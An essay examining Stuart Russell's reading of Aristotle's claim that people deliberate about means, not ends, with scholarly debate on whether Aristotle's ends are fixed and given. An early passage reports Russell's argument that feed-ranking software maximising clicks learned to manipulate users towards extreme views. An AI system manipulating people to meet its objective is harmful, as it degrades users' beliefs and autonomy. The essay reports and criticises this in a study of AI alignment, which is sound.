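# Aristotle on deliberating about means, and Stuart Russell's account of where AI's standard model came from

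## What Russell says about Aristotle

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, a treatise from the fourth century BC, Aristotle asks what the good life is for human beings. According to *Aristotle's Ethics*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people ask what the good is because a fuller understanding will help them achieve it. Book III, on responsibility, starts from the observation that people praise and blame one another for what they do voluntarily. It then covers choice, deliberation (working out what to do about things in one's own power) and wish. In the chapter on deliberation, Aristotle writes, "We deliberate not about ends but about means" (W. D. Ross's English translation). An end is whatever someone acts for the sake of, as a doctor acts for the sake of health.

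Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author with Peter Norvig of an AI textbook that more than 1,300 universities use, draws on that sentence in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), a book for general readers. He suggests that Aristotle's chapter may have set the pattern for Western thinking about rationality, the tradition from which AI later took its definition of intelligence, though he thinks that definition is wrong for machines.

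### The standard model

Early in the book, Russell writes that people are intelligent "to the extent that our actions can be expected to achieve our objectives". He says that researchers defined machine intelligence the same way from the beginnings of AI, with "their" in place of "our". He counts perceiving, learning, inventing and so on as intelligence because they help a person or machine act successfully.

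Machines have no objectives until somebody supplies them, so engineers write an objective down, build a machine that optimises it, and let the machine run. Russell calls this the standard model, and he finds it well outside AI. Control engineers minimise a cost function, which typically measures how far a system such as a jumbo jet or an insulin pump deviates from the desired behaviour. Statisticians minimise an expected loss, operations researchers maximise a sum of rewards over time, and economists design policies to maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups.

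Russell thinks the weak point is the objective, because a capable machine will achieve its objective even if it is the wrong one. His example is the software that selects items for social media feeds, which companies typically design to maximise the probability that a user clicks. The software can raise that probability by showing people things they like, or by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell argues that the algorithms learned to change people, pushing them towards more extreme views, though he concedes in an endnote that a simple supervised learning algorithm may not have this effect. He takes the worry about objectives from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

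Russell starts the second chapter by advising anyone who has reached a dead end to go back and find the wrong turn, and he himself goes back to ancient Greece.

### The passage, sentence by sentence

Russell begins by saying that, from the earliest Greek philosophy onwards, thinkers have tied intelligence to the ability to perceive, reason and act successfully. In endnote 11 he explains that he is pointing to the roots of the present-day concept of intelligence, not describing *nous*, a Greek word often translated "intellect", which had a variety of related meanings. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not cover the passage he quotes next, which concerns deliberation and does not mention *nous*. After quoting the passage he tells the reader what it says, and he can be right or wrong about that whatever he meant by intelligence.

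In *Human Compatible*, Russell credits Aristotle with studying both logic and practical reasoning, the process of deciding how to act. Russell says this process involves deducing that a certain course of action would achieve a desired goal. He then quotes about 130 words of Aristotle, who says that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. They take the end for granted and look for a way to bring it about, then for a way to bring *that* about, until they reach a first step. They give up if they run into an impossibility, such as needing money they cannot get, but if the thing looks possible, they try to do it.

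Russell is careful about the passage's influence, writing that "one might argue" it set the tone for the next two thousand years or so of Western thought about rationality. He gives no reference for this claim. Endnote 12 only locates the quotation, at Book III, chapter 3, 1112b (scholars cite Aristotle by the page and column of a standard Greek edition). Soon after, he describes later mathematicians as "generalizing Aristotle's proposal", but he does not show that any of them got the idea from Aristotle.

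Russell says without hedging that the end, for Aristotle, is "what the person wants" and is "fixed and given". Aristotle writes that deliberators *assume* the end, and someone can assume an end while working on one problem without holding it fixed for good. Healing is also not obviously what the doctor wants, since it is the purpose of doctors whatever a particular doctor feels like doing. Whether Aristotle would accept Russell's stronger wording depends on a good deal outside this passage.

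Russell also takes Aristotle to mean that the rational action is the one which, by logical deduction across a sequence of actions, "easily and best" produces the end. This turns Aristotle's description of how people deliberate into a standard for rational action, though the word "rational" does not occur in the lines Russell quotes. Still, the difference is smaller than it looks, since Aristotle says at the start of the chapter that he means the deliberation of a sensible man, not that of a fool or a madman.

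Russell finds Aristotle's proposal reasonable but incomplete, because it "omits the issue of uncertainty". His first example is a trip to the airport. He is writing in Paris on a Sunday, his flight to Rome leaves at 2:15 on Tuesday, and the airport is about forty-five minutes away. If he sets off around 11:30, he should have plenty of time, but he will spend an hour or more in the departure area and could still miss the flight because of traffic jams or a taxi strike. Setting off on Monday would be much safer but would mean a night in the lounge. Any sane plan weighs the chance of success against what must be given up to improve it, and Russell sees nothing in Aristotle's procedure for doing this. His second example is a plan to buy a house by buying a lottery ticket and winning a million dollars. He says this plan produces the end "easily and best", but it will almost certainly fail.

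Russell says that mathematicians studying gambling supplied the missing treatment of uncertainty, and that their work eventually led to the rule that a rational agent maximises expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. But Aristotle may not have left uncertainty out, since shortly before the quoted lines he writes that people deliberate about things whose outcome is obscure.

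### The quotation beside Ross's translation

Russell doesn't name a translator, but most of his wording matches Ross's translation. Comparing the two shows what Russell cut, and also a change that isn't marked with an ellipsis.

The first cut removes the example of a statesman, who does not deliberate whether to produce law and order, and the words "nor does any one else deliberate about his end". Russell should have kept those words, which are some of his best evidence. They extend Aristotle's point to everybody, and without them a sceptic could answer that he was talking only about professions, where the end comes with the job. Aristotle repeats the point some lines after Russell's quotation stops: "the end cannot be a subject of deliberation, but only the means". Russell was therefore not hiding inconvenient evidence with this cut.

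The second cut comes after "the first cause". It removes a remark that this cause is last in the order of discovery, and a comparison between deliberating and analysing a geometrical construction. The comparison helps to explain a line that Russell keeps, which says that what is last in analysis is first in "becoming". The line is rather mysterious alone, but it means that the last step a deliberator works out is the first one to take. Russell also ends the quotation just before Aristotle defines "possible" things as those that people might bring about by their own efforts, which in a sense include the efforts of their friends.

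The unmarked change is in the middle of the passage. In Ross's version, deliberators who see several ways to reach an end "consider by which it is most easily and best produced". Russell's version has only "and if it seems easily and best produced thereby", which leaves out the several ways. As a result, the next clause, about an end that people can achieve "by one means only", no longer has anything to contrast with.

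The origin of this wording is unclear, but it predates *Human Compatible*. It was already in the second edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2003), which presented the passage as an algorithm that AI programmers eventually implemented. The missing words matter there because Russell and Norvig object that goal-based analysis gives no guidance when several actions would achieve the goal. In Ross's translation, Aristotle says to pick the one that achieves it most easily and best. That advice is thin, and it gives no way of weighing "easily" against "best" when they conflict, but it addresses exactly the case they say is missing. When Russell retold the story in 2019, he dropped that objection and made uncertainty the main one.

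### Shorter and bolder in 2022

Russell told the story again in two 2022 essays. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* takes its title from the book's subtitle, and *If We Succeed* appeared with the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Both essays shorten the quotation in the same way. They give the opening sentence about ends and means, an ellipsis, and then "[We] assume the end", followed by the search for means and the altered clause about "easily and best". They leave out the doctor, the orator, the chain of means, and the point about giving up.

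Russell replaces "They" with "[We]". The change is partly a grammatical repair, because "They" had nobody to refer to once he had cut the doctor and the orator. It also makes the sentence look like a statement about everyone, whereas the longer quotation used particular professions as examples. This hardly distorts Aristotle, who did say that nobody deliberates about his end, in words Russell had cut three years earlier.

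What Russell puts around the quotation matters more. In both essays he asks what "intelligence" means for someone designing an AI system, and replies that Aristotle "gave one answer". Straight after the quotation Russell restates it: an intelligent or rational action is "one that can be expected to achieve one's objectives". That is very nearly the definition behind the standard model. In the 2019 book he gave the definition in the first chapter, as the upshot of two thousand years of self-examination, and brought Aristotle in later as a possible source of the tradition. Here he offers it as a paraphrase of Aristotle. "One might argue" has gone too, and Russell writes flatly that this line of thinking has persisted to the present day. (To be fair, "gave one answer" is a smaller claim than setting the tone for two millennia.)

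Russell's 2022 paraphrase also gives Aristotle a modern definition that, by Russell's own account, came later. An action that "can be expected to" succeed is one chosen under uncertainty, which Russell says Aristotle's theory left out. Two sentences later, he credits the seventeenth-century philosopher Antoine Arnauld with broadening the theory to include it.

Russell added an afterword for the 2023 reissue of *Human Compatible* but left the Aristotle passage as it was.

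### What the history is for

Russell calls the definition "perfectly reasonable" for human beings, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, and asks whose they would pursue otherwise. He doesn't blame Aristotle. He thinks the mistake came in the 1940s and 1950s, when the new field of AI needed a notion of intelligence and applied this one to machines, which have no such entitlement. On this account, capable researchers could adopt a bad definition without noticing because it was familiar and had caused no trouble when applied to people.

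Russell's argument against the standard model does not depend on his account of where it came from, though. If Aristotle had never written about deliberation, it would be just as hard to write down everything people care about in a form that a machine could safely maximise.

Russell proposes replacing the standard model with machines that pursue our objectives but do not start out knowing them. In the terms of his quotation, such a machine has to find out what the end is instead of assuming it. He states three principles: the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences; it is initially uncertain what those preferences are; and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Because what people do is evidence about what the machine is supposed to achieve, it has a reason to ask permission, accept correction and let people switch it off. Russell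 and his colleagues model this as an "assistance game", in which the robot's job is to maximise a payoff that only the human knows. The standard model would be the special case in which someone had managed to specify the objective completely and correctly.

Russell's page on Aristotle makes three claims that could be true or false separately. The first is that Aristotle's deliberator deduces a sequence of actions leading to the end and has no way to handle uncertainty. Aristotle's chapter on deliberation is enough to settle most of this. The second is that ends are what the person wants and are fixed before the reasoning starts. For this claim, the rest of the *Ethics* and the Greek phrase that Ross translates as "means" matter as much as the chapter. The third, that Aristotle influenced later thinkers, needs different evidence. They could have understood Aristotle and ignored him, or built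 a tradition on a misreading, so the claim can only be checked against what they wrote and whom they credited.

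## How deliberation works in Nicomachean Ethics III.3

Before describing how people deliberate, Aristotle works out what they can deliberate about, mostly by elimination. He rules out eternal facts, such as the diagonal of a square having no common measure with its side. He also rules out the solstices, which always happen the same way, and finding treasure, which is a matter of chance. He excludes many human affairs too, since no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians, a distant people. People don't deliberate about any of these things because they can't bring them about by their own efforts.

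That leaves the things in our power, but some of those need no deliberation either. Someone who can write doesn't deliberate about how to form letters. People deliberate about medical treatment and making money, and more about navigation than about gymnastics, because navigation is a less exact art.

### From wish to decision

The deliberator starts with an end, which comes from wish, Aristotle's term for the desire for an end seen as good. People can wish for things they can't bring about, such as living forever or a particular athlete winning. The deliberator works backwards from the end, as in the passage Russell quotes, and compares the means where there are several. Sometimes he needs a tool, and sometimes he has the tool and must work out how to use it.

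Unless the deliberator runs into something impossible, he arrives at a step he can take. The result is a decision (Ross translates the word as "choice"), which Aristotle defines as a deliberate desire for something in our power. So deliberation ends in wanting to do something, not just a belief about what would work.

Deliberation also has to take some facts for granted. We perceive, for example, whether this is bread and whether it is properly baked. Aristotle says that if people deliberated about everything, they would go on forever.

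### A triangle and a patient

The comparison with geometry refers to a method called analysis, in which a geometer imagines that the figure is already there and asks what it depends on. Suppose the problem is to draw an equilateral triangle on a given line AB. The geometer imagines the finished triangle, with its third corner at C. C is as far from A as B is, so it lies on the circle around A that passes through B. Likewise, it lies on the circle around B that passes through A. Anyone with a compass can draw those two circles, so the analysis stops there. The drawing begins with the circles, which the analysis reached last. The geometer then marks a point where they cross and joins it to A and B.

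Aristotle's comparison between deliberation and geometry is about the order of the steps. He says that all deliberation is investigation but that mathematical investigation is not deliberation.

Aristotle, in *Metaphysics* VII.7, gives a fuller example than any in the *Ethics* chapter. A physician starts from knowing what health is. If the patient is to be healthy, his body must be in a uniform, or balanced, state. If it is to be balanced, it must be warm. The physician can warm it by rubbing, so he rubs. Aristotle calls the part that runs from health back to rubbing "thinking", and the part that runs from rubbing forward to health "making". (He adds that warmth may be a part of health and not just something that leads to it, which matters for what he counts as a means.)

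### The same search in a computer

AI researchers call the corresponding technique regression planning, or backward search. Russell (2010), in *Classical Planning*, a chapter of his textbook with Norvig, describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold before anyone can perform it, and its effects, which make some facts true ("add" them) and others false ("delete" them). The planner starts with a set of goals, g, and picks an action, a, that could be the last step of the plan. It then works out what would have to be true just before that step:

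g′ = (g − Add(a)) ∪ Precond(a)

The planner removes from the current set of goals, g, those that the action achieves, and adds whatever the action needs. This gives a new set of goals, g′, and the planner repeats the process until everything left in the set is already true. The action must add something in g and delete nothing in it, so an action that achieves two goals out of three but undoes the third cannot be the last step.

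*Regression Planning*, a section of another AI textbook, has an example in which a robot must ensure both that Sam no longer wants coffee and that the robot is holding coffee. Delivering coffee satisfies Sam but leaves the robot without any, so the last step can be picking up coffee but not delivering it. Replacing the goal "robot has coffee" with the preconditions for picking it up means the new goals are that Sam doesn't want coffee and that the robot is in the coffee shop without coffee. The robot therefore has to deliver one cup and then go back for another.

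The physician's last line of thought fits the formula easily. His goal is a warm patient. Rubbing adds warmth and requires, say, that the patient be within reach. He is, so the search ends. As in Aristotle, the goal comes first, the reasoning runs backwards, and perception can supply the facts at which it stops. Working backwards can also shorten the search. In the textbook's example, a program that has to buy one particular book and searches forwards without guidance might have to consider ten billion possible purchases, while a program that starts from owning the book finds the right purchase at once.

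The match is looser elsewhere. Rubbing is the only step the physician performs. Balance and warmth are states of the patient's body, so a programmer would have to turn the links between them into actions or list all the states as effects of rubbing. Aristotle also follows one end at a time in this chapter, so he has no equivalent of the rule against deleting another goal. He says people give up when they reach an impossibility, but he doesn't say whether they first go back and try another route, as a planning program would.

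Russell reports that by the time of the 2010 edition most planning systems searched forwards, because it is harder to find good estimates of the remaining distance to the goal when searching backwards through sets of states.

### Is it logical deduction?

Russell says that Aristotle's deliberator deduces that a course of action would achieve the goal. This describes checking a plan better than it describes finding one. Once the physician has worked out the chain of means, he can deduce that rubbing will make the patient healthy, because rubbing will warm the body, warmth will balance it, and a balanced body is healthy. But he cannot deduce that he should rub the patient from the fact that rubbing produces warmth, since a hot bath might do so too. He has to think of the options and choose between them.

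Even the forward check is a strict deduction only if every link always holds, and Aristotle says that deliberation concerns things that happen in a certain way "for the most part". Rubbing usually warms people, but it might not warm this patient. Kakas (2025), in *Aristotle's Original Idea For and Against Logic in the era of AI*, gives a modern example. Turning on a switch normally produces light, but someone who learns that the power is off has to withdraw that conclusion. No extra information can overturn a strict deduction. Kakas, writing as an AI researcher and not an Aristotle scholar, thinks Aristotle saw the need for this weaker kind of reasoning but never gave a full account of it.

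In Book VI, Aristotle argues that practical wisdom, the virtue of deliberating well, cannot be scientific knowledge. Science involves demonstration, his strictest kind of proof, and nobody can demonstrate things whose first principles could be otherwise. This doesn't rule out a looser kind of deduction, and Russell has some support here. The philosopher David Wiggins notes in *Weakness of Will, Commensurability, and the Objects of Deliberation and Desire* (1980) that Aristotle calls some patterns of practical reasoning "syllogisms", his word for deductions. One premise concerns something good, the other concerns what is possible, and the conclusion is an action. But Wiggins says that Aristotle uses the word because of an analogy between drawing a conclusion and acting. "Logical deduction" is therefore a fair description of part of what the deliberator does, but it describes the search for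 means and their comparison poorly.

### The lottery, the airport and the storm

At 1112b8–9 Aristotle confines deliberation to things whose outcome is obscure or indeterminate, so Russell's complaint that he "omits the issue of uncertainty" is wrong as it stands. (The Greek behind "indeterminate" may be corrupt, but "obscure" is enough to make the point.) Aristotle says we don't deliberate where there is no doubt, as with the alphabet. He also observes that people cope with doubt on important questions by calling in others, because they don't trust themselves to decide.

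Aristotle's account can also handle Russell's plan to buy a house by winning the lottery. Russell can buy a ticket, but winning, like finding treasure, is not within his power, so the chain of means breaks at that step. Russell says the lottery plan and the airport plan differ only in degree. Aristotle could answer that taxis usually get to the airport, whereas winning the lottery is pure chance.

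The airport example raises a harder problem. Setting off on Tuesday at 11:30 and setting off on Monday will both usually get Russell onto his flight, so "for the most part" describes both plans. Suppose the Tuesday plan works 95 times in 100 and the Monday plan 99 times. Whether the difference is worth a night in the departure lounge depends on how bad it would be to miss the flight. It might be worth it for a daughter's wedding but not for a weekend away. To choose, Russell has to weigh each plan's chance of success against what is at stake, and Aristotle doesn't explain how to do this in the chapter. He says only that people try to do a thing if it "appears possible", and both plans appear possible.

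Aristotle knew that people give up things they value for safety. Two chapters earlier, he discusses sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would do this in the abstract, he says, but any sensible man does it to save himself and his crew. He adds that it is sometimes hard to determine "what should be chosen at what cost". Russell has this kind of trade-off in mind, and Aristotle leaves it to judgement in the particular case. A captain in a storm may have nothing better to go on, but a programmer who wants a machine to use judgement has to specify what that involves.

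So Russell should have said that Aristotle has no method for weighing probabilities. Russell's original complaint applies better to the planners in his own textbook. His chapter on classical planning assumes that the planner can observe everything relevant and that every action has a predictable result. Aristotle would say there is much less to deliberate about in such a world.

### Does "easily and best" mean maximising?

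A doctor who compares two treatments that would both cure the patient is choosing between two ways of reaching the same result, not trying to produce as much health as possible. He maximises only in the sense that he takes the better option. The word Ross translates as "best" is *kallista*, from *kalos* ("fine" or "noble"), so Aristotle may be thinking of how admirable a means is as well as how effective.

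*De Anima*, Aristotle's treatise on the soul, offers better evidence for maximising. At III.11, 434a7–10, he says that deciding whether to do this or that takes calculation, and that one must measure by a single standard, since one pursues what is greater. He seems to be describing someone who ranks every option on one scale and chooses the highest.

Wiggins argues that Aristotle had no such scale. In the *Politics* (1283a3) Aristotle calls the idea that everything is commensurable absurd, and in the *Eudemian Ethics* (1243b22) he denies that knowledge and money have a common measure. Wiggins also finds no sign in the *Nicomachean Ethics* of a measure that captures all the value of the noble, the useful and the pleasant. On his reading, the *De Anima* passage requires only that, whenever someone has to act, he can ask which option is better from the point of view of eudaimonia (living well,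 or flourishing) and see the answer. A person can judge that visiting a sick friend is better than finishing some work without thinking that the visit contains more units of anything.

Aristotle says that eudaimonia must be "lacking in nothing". Wiggins takes this to require only what someone who had chosen eudaimonia would think worth bothering with, not everything that anyone might value. A life could meet that standard without containing the largest possible amount of good.

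Kakas reaches a similar conclusion from AI. Eudaimonia has many dimensions, which vary with the occasion, so an ethical decision theory cannot simply look for the action that maximises it. Kakas thinks that Aristotle wanted people to find balanced solutions that are good enough, and to get better at this through habit. The argument is weaker than Wiggins's, because one can give each of many criteria a weight and maximise the total. Kakas has to show that no set of weights would work. Kakas also says that considerations such as safety sometimes take precedence over eudaimonia. It's hard to see how they could if eudaimonia is the highest end, because someone who runs out of a burning building is presumably protecting his chance of living well.

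Russell could accept everything Wiggins says about values and still describe Aristotle's good deliberator as a maximiser. For Russell, maximising expected utility describes a person's choices from the outside, and the person need not calculate anything. Someone on a bicycle without brakes who would rather hit a wall at ten miles an hour than at twenty is choosing the higher expected utility. If Aristotle's deliberator can always say which of two options is better, and his answers are consistent, then a mathematician may be able to assign numbers that match his ranking, although Aristotle doesn't supply any himself. For *expected* utility, the deliberator would also need consistent preferences between gambles, and Aristotle doesn't explain how to rank those.

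## Whether Aristotle's ends are fixed and given

The Greek phrase that Ross translates as "means" is *ta pros to telos*, literally "the things toward the end", and something can be toward an end by being part of it. The warmth that Aristotle's physician produces, for example, may be part of health, which makes "means" an odd word for it. Russell quotes a translation that has only "means", and concludes that the end is "what the person wants" and is "fixed and given". Whether he is right depends partly on how much the Greek phrase covers.

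### Drugs and dinners

Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, separates two meanings of the phrase. It can mean an instrument that causes an already specific and settled end, as a drug relieves pain. It can also mean a constituent, something whose existence in itself counts as partly or fully achieving the end.

Someone with a headache wants her head to stop hurting, and she knows this before she thinks of a drug. She could fully describe the relief without mentioning the drug, and if a nap worked as well, she would lose nothing by taking one instead. Her end is the same after she deliberates as before.

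Suppose a host wants to give a good dinner for four friends, one of them a vegetarian. He needs an oven, and he has to choose between a risotto that everyone can share and a roast with a separate plate for the vegetarian. The oven is an instrument for making the dinner, whereas the risotto would be the dinner, or most of it. If he chooses the risotto because he wants everyone to eat the same thing, he has partly settled what a good dinner is on this occasion.

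In Book VI of the *Ethics*, Aristotle says that philosophical wisdom produces happiness "as health produces health", rather than as medicine produces health, because it is part of the virtue that makes a person happy. He therefore recognised that ends can have constituents, whether or not he had them in mind in the chapter on deliberation.

The fact that ends have constituents does not by itself refute Russell. If the host had begun with a complete menu, the risotto would already be part of his end, and he would have nothing left to settle. Russell's gloss faces a problem only if people start with ends too vague to act on and use reason to fill them in. Wiggins thinks this is normal outside technical work. *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends* (Cammack, 2013) quotes him in order to reject this view. In the quoted passage, Wiggins says that someone may want a satisfying profession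 or an amusing evening, and cannot start looking for means until they see what would really count as one.

### Reason fills in the end

Most scholars of the last couple of generations, including John Cooper, Terence Irwin and Martha Nussbaum, have read Aristotle's denial that we deliberate about ends much as Wiggins does. They take him to mean that nobody deliberates about an end while deliberating about how to reach it. A doctor doesn't ask whether to heal while he is treating someone, but he may have asked years earlier whether to become a doctor. He can also ask what living well consists in. In Nussbaum's example, one can always ask whether life would be less rich and complete without friendship.

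These scholars most need the passage at 1142b31–33, where Aristotle describes excellence in deliberation as correctness about what conduces to the end "of which practical wisdom is the true apprehension". If "of which" refers to the end, as Wiggins reads it, then practical wisdom, a virtue of the intellect, grasps the end. But in the Greek, as in English, "of which" could instead refer to what conduces to the end, in which case the line does not support his view.

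Aristotle also says in Book VI that a practically wise person deliberates about what contributes to the good life in general, not just to health or strength. Such a person aims, by calculation, at the best thing that human beings can achieve through action. These remarks fit Wiggins's reading, though they don't settle where the person got his idea of the best.

Wiggins also argues from Aristotle's remark that choices reveal character better than actions do. Two people may both repay a loan, one because he thinks honesty belongs to a good life and the other because he is afraid of being sued. If choice were only finding efficient means to an end that everyone shares, choices would show people's competence rather than their character. Wiggins infers that people's choices express different ideas of what the end is.

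Cammack objects that this reading erases the distinction between ends and the things toward them. If working out "what is to count as the end" is deliberation about things toward the end, she asks, what would deliberation about the end itself be? Aristotle denies several times that people deliberate about ends, and he relies on the distinction throughout his ethics, which would be strange if people could deliberate about both. She also points out that he never uses *bouleuesthai* ("to deliberate") for his own inquiries into happiness, which he describes as considering, examining, searching and defining.

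We can answer the first of these objections with the example of the host. He never asks whether to give a good dinner, only what would count as one, so a good dinner remains his end and the risotto remains something toward it. Novoa Artigas (2015), in *En torno al problema de que "no deliberamos sobre los fines"*, applies the same distinction to a whole life. Nobody can help wanting to live well, so we don't deliberate about whether to, but people disagree about what living well consists in and have to think about it. Cammack's evidence about Aristotle's verbs is harder to answer, because it suggests that he reserved the word "deliberation" for something narrower than all of this thinking.

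If Wiggins is right, the end is "fixed and given" only during a particular deliberation, and only under a general description such as "healing" or "living well". Russell's standard model requires much more, since a machine needs a more detailed objective than "living well".

### Character sets the goal

Moss (2011), in *Virtue Makes the Goal Right*, gives reason a smaller role. Aristotle says at 1144a7–9 that virtue makes us aim at the right target and practical wisdom makes us do what leads to it. Many scholars try to explain this line away, but Moss takes it at face value. By "virtue" she means good character, which people acquire by habit rather than argument. A child whose parents make her share her toys may come to enjoy sharing, and to see it as good, before anyone explains why.

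*Aristotle on Practical Wisdom and the End of Action* (Sapkota 2016) explains how Moss thinks this works. Repeated experience of good actions builds up a general picture of such actions as good. The intellect turns this picture into something it can reason from, but the content comes from character. Practical wisdom is still needed, because a generous person who wants to act generously must work out whether that means lending a friend money today or refusing to. Moss counts this among the things toward the goal, so she too takes the Greek phrase to cover more than instrumental means.

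Her best evidence may come from the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle's other major work on the subject. He asks there whether virtue makes the goal right or the things toward the goal. He answers that virtue makes the goal right, because people have to lay down the goal as a starting-point rather than arrive at it by reasoning (1227b23–25).

Sapkota defends the intellectualists, who think that practical wisdom helps to determine the goal, and begins with the context of the line about the target. Aristotle has asked what use practical wisdom would be to someone who was already good. On Sapkota's reading, Aristotle supposes for the sake of argument that a person has virtue, and therefore the right target, and points out that this person would still need practical wisdom to reach it. Later Aristotle says that nobody can be good in the strict sense without practical wisdom. So the line does not show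 that character could find the target alone. This is a good reply about that line, but it doesn't address the passage in the *Eudemian Ethics*.

Sapkota also appeals to Aristotle's argument that the human good is the excellence of the rational part of the soul. If a non-rational state determines our goals, choosing the right ones seems to be no part of the human good, which would be bizarre. Moss could answer that Aristotle gives the desiring part of the soul a share in reason, because it can listen to reason as a child listens to a father.

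Sapkota's remaining argument is that virtue can't be necessary for having the right goal, because the incontinent person has the right goal without having virtue. He knows what he should do but gives in to temptation. Moss could reply that he grasps the goal only incompletely. Sapkota argues that Moss would then have to explain what would complete his grasp, and that habit does not seem to be enough.

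Moss admits an exception that may be a bigger problem for her reading. At the end of the *Ethics*, Aristotle says that the happiest life is one of contemplation, the exercise of theoretical understanding for its own sake. Practising generosity and courage doesn't give anyone experience of contemplation. In a 2012 book, Moss accepts that practical wisdom supplies the ultimate end for people who recognise the life of contemplation as best, though she thinks the intellect reaches that end by abstracting from something that character provides. The exception is awkward for her reading because it concerns the life Aristotle ranks highest.

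Still, if Moss is broadly right, Russell is right to say "given", since the goal comes from outside reason. The goal is "fixed" only in the sense that argument won't shift it. Habits produced it, and new habits could slowly change it.

### Nature sets it

Cammack thinks Aristotle meant literally his denial that we deliberate about ends, and that this denial does not make ends irrational. For Aristotle, people deliberate only about what is in their power. In the *Eudemian Ethics* he says that nobody chooses to be healthy, but that people choose to take a walk or sit down for the sake of being healthy. They can't simply decide to be healthy, and they certainly can't decide whether health is good.

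The same goes for friendship, honour and virtue, on Cammack's account. These are part of eudaimonia by nature, and a life without friendship would be poorer whatever anyone decided. People can still try to define eudaimonia, but she regards this as philosophy, which is work for *nous*, here meaning the part of the intellect that grasps starting-points.

She also has a new answer to the point about the doctor's career. Aristotle usually assigns ends to activities and not to people, so healing is the end of medicine. Someone becomes a doctor in order to live well, perhaps because the work brings knowledge, honour and money. Anyone who said that healing was the end of his whole life would seem a monomaniac. Cammack therefore thinks that scholars who say the doctor once deliberated about healing have confused medicine's end with his own. He chose medicine, and healing came with it. (She does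 allow whole communities to change what medicine is for. They can decide by law, for example, whether assisted suicide is part of treating a patient well.)

Cammack argues that Aristotle needed ends that nobody chooses. If every end were open to choice, a person who kept asking why he was doing something would eventually have no answer except that he felt like it.

But people disagree about how to live. Novoa Artigas argues that what belongs to the nature of a species should appear in its normal members, so nature can't be what gives people their conflicting ideas of the good life. Cammack could reply that people agree on which things are good and go wrong about something else. She says that a bad man sees that wealth is good but not that he can have too much of it. But how much wealth belongs in a good life is itself a question about what living well consists in, and people have to answer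 it in practice.

Aristotle says that Thales and Anaxagoras, two early philosophers, had theoretical wisdom but not practical wisdom, because they did not know what was to their own advantage and did not seek human goods. Novoa Artigas uses this contrast to argue that thinking about how to live is practical from the start. If so, Cammack cannot easily assign the question of what happiness is to theoretical reason.

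Cammack's disagreement with Wiggins may be smaller than it looks. She says that a trip to the pub, a game of pool and a night in front of the television are possible means to an amusing evening, and that nobody needs a sharper definition of "amusing evening" to choose between them. But if all goes well, the trip to the pub *is* the amusing evening, which makes it a constituent of the end rather than a separate cause, as a drug is of relief. Cammack and Wiggins agree about what the person choosing is thinking about, but disagree about whether that counts as deliberating about his end.

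Cammack's reading supports "fixed and given" best, since nature gives everyone the same ultimate end and no individual can change it. But it also makes "what the person wants" seem less accurate, because healing is the end of medicine and need not be the doctor's own end.

### Was Aristotle a Humean?

Scholars have worked hard on this sentence partly because they worry it implies that Aristotle agreed with David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that reason serves desire. Irwin argues that if reason can only find means to ends that come from desire, it cannot influence anyone's choice of an ultimate end.

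Pearson (2020), in *How to Argue about Aristotle about Practical Reason*, divides the Humean theory of motivation into three principles, and rejecting any one of them is enough to reject the theory. He thinks Aristotle plausibly accepts two of them: that no single state of mind is both a belief and a desire, and that nobody is motivated to act without some desire. He sees some grounds for thinking that Aristotle rejects the third, that reasoning can produce a new desire only by starting from an old one. If Aristotle rejects it, then on his view people could reason their way to wanting something that served none of their existing desires.

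Howard Curzer, replying to Pearson, prefers a mixed view, in which the goal is sometimes specified by reason, sometimes by desire, and sometimes by both. He adds that even if Aristotle were technically a Humean, Aristotle would still reject the doctrines that attract Humeans to the theory. This matters for Russell's gloss because showing that goals, for Aristotle, ultimately come from desire would not show that he thought one goal was as good as another.

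### Wishing for the wrong thing

Aristotle would agree with Russell that people want their ends, since wish is a kind of desire. But in III.4 he asks whether people wish for what is really good or for whatever seems good to them, and neither answer satisfies him. The first implies that a man who aims at something bad has not wished for it, though he plainly has, and the second implies that nothing is by nature worth wishing for.

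Aristotle answers that the real good is the proper object of wish, while each person wishes for what appears good to him. He compares this to health. Truly wholesome things are wholesome for a body in good condition, but other things may be wholesome for a sick one, and the same goes for what is bitter or sweet. The good person judges correctly, and Aristotle calls him a "norm and measure". Other people go wrong mostly because of pleasure, which looks good when it isn't.

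A wish can therefore be mistaken in a way that thirst cannot. *Wish, Deliberation, and Action*, a 2004 Harvard dissertation, makes the related point that wishing involves reflectively endorsing something that attracts us. As Wiggins puts it, we wish for the good because we think it good, not the other way round. So someone who discovers that his end isn't good loses his reason for wishing for it.

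Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, a paper that disputes Russell's use of Aristotle, note that Russell understands human objectives as economists understand preferences. On that view, people can have inconsistent preferences or choose bad ways of satisfying them, but a consistent preference can't be irrational just because its object is bad. By contrast, Wiggins, Moss and Cammack all think that, for Aristotle, people can get the end itself wrong, so "what the person wants" is at best part of what Aristotle means by an end.

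### Cleverness

In VI.12, Aristotle describes cleverness (*deinotes*), the ability to do what leads to a target and to hit it. Cleverness deserves praise if the target is noble, but it is ruthless if the target is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a good target, and Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

Russell's definition of intelligence looks much like a definition of what Aristotle calls cleverness, since both measure people against their own objectives. Ebenezer, a miser in an example from Sparks and Wright, works tirelessly for money, neglects his relationships and other interests, and has perfectly consistent preferences. If his methods are good, he is highly intelligent by Russell's definition. Aristotle would call him clever but deny that he has practical wisdom.

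Aristotle's cleverness and Russell's intelligence are alike in the main respect, which is that having a bad target doesn't make someone less clever or less intelligent. But Aristotle speaks of hitting the target, whereas Russell speaks of what can be expected to achieve it, so for Russell a sound plan that fails through bad luck still counts as intelligent. Russell's definition also covers perceiving and learning, while Aristotle's cleverness is one capacity among several.

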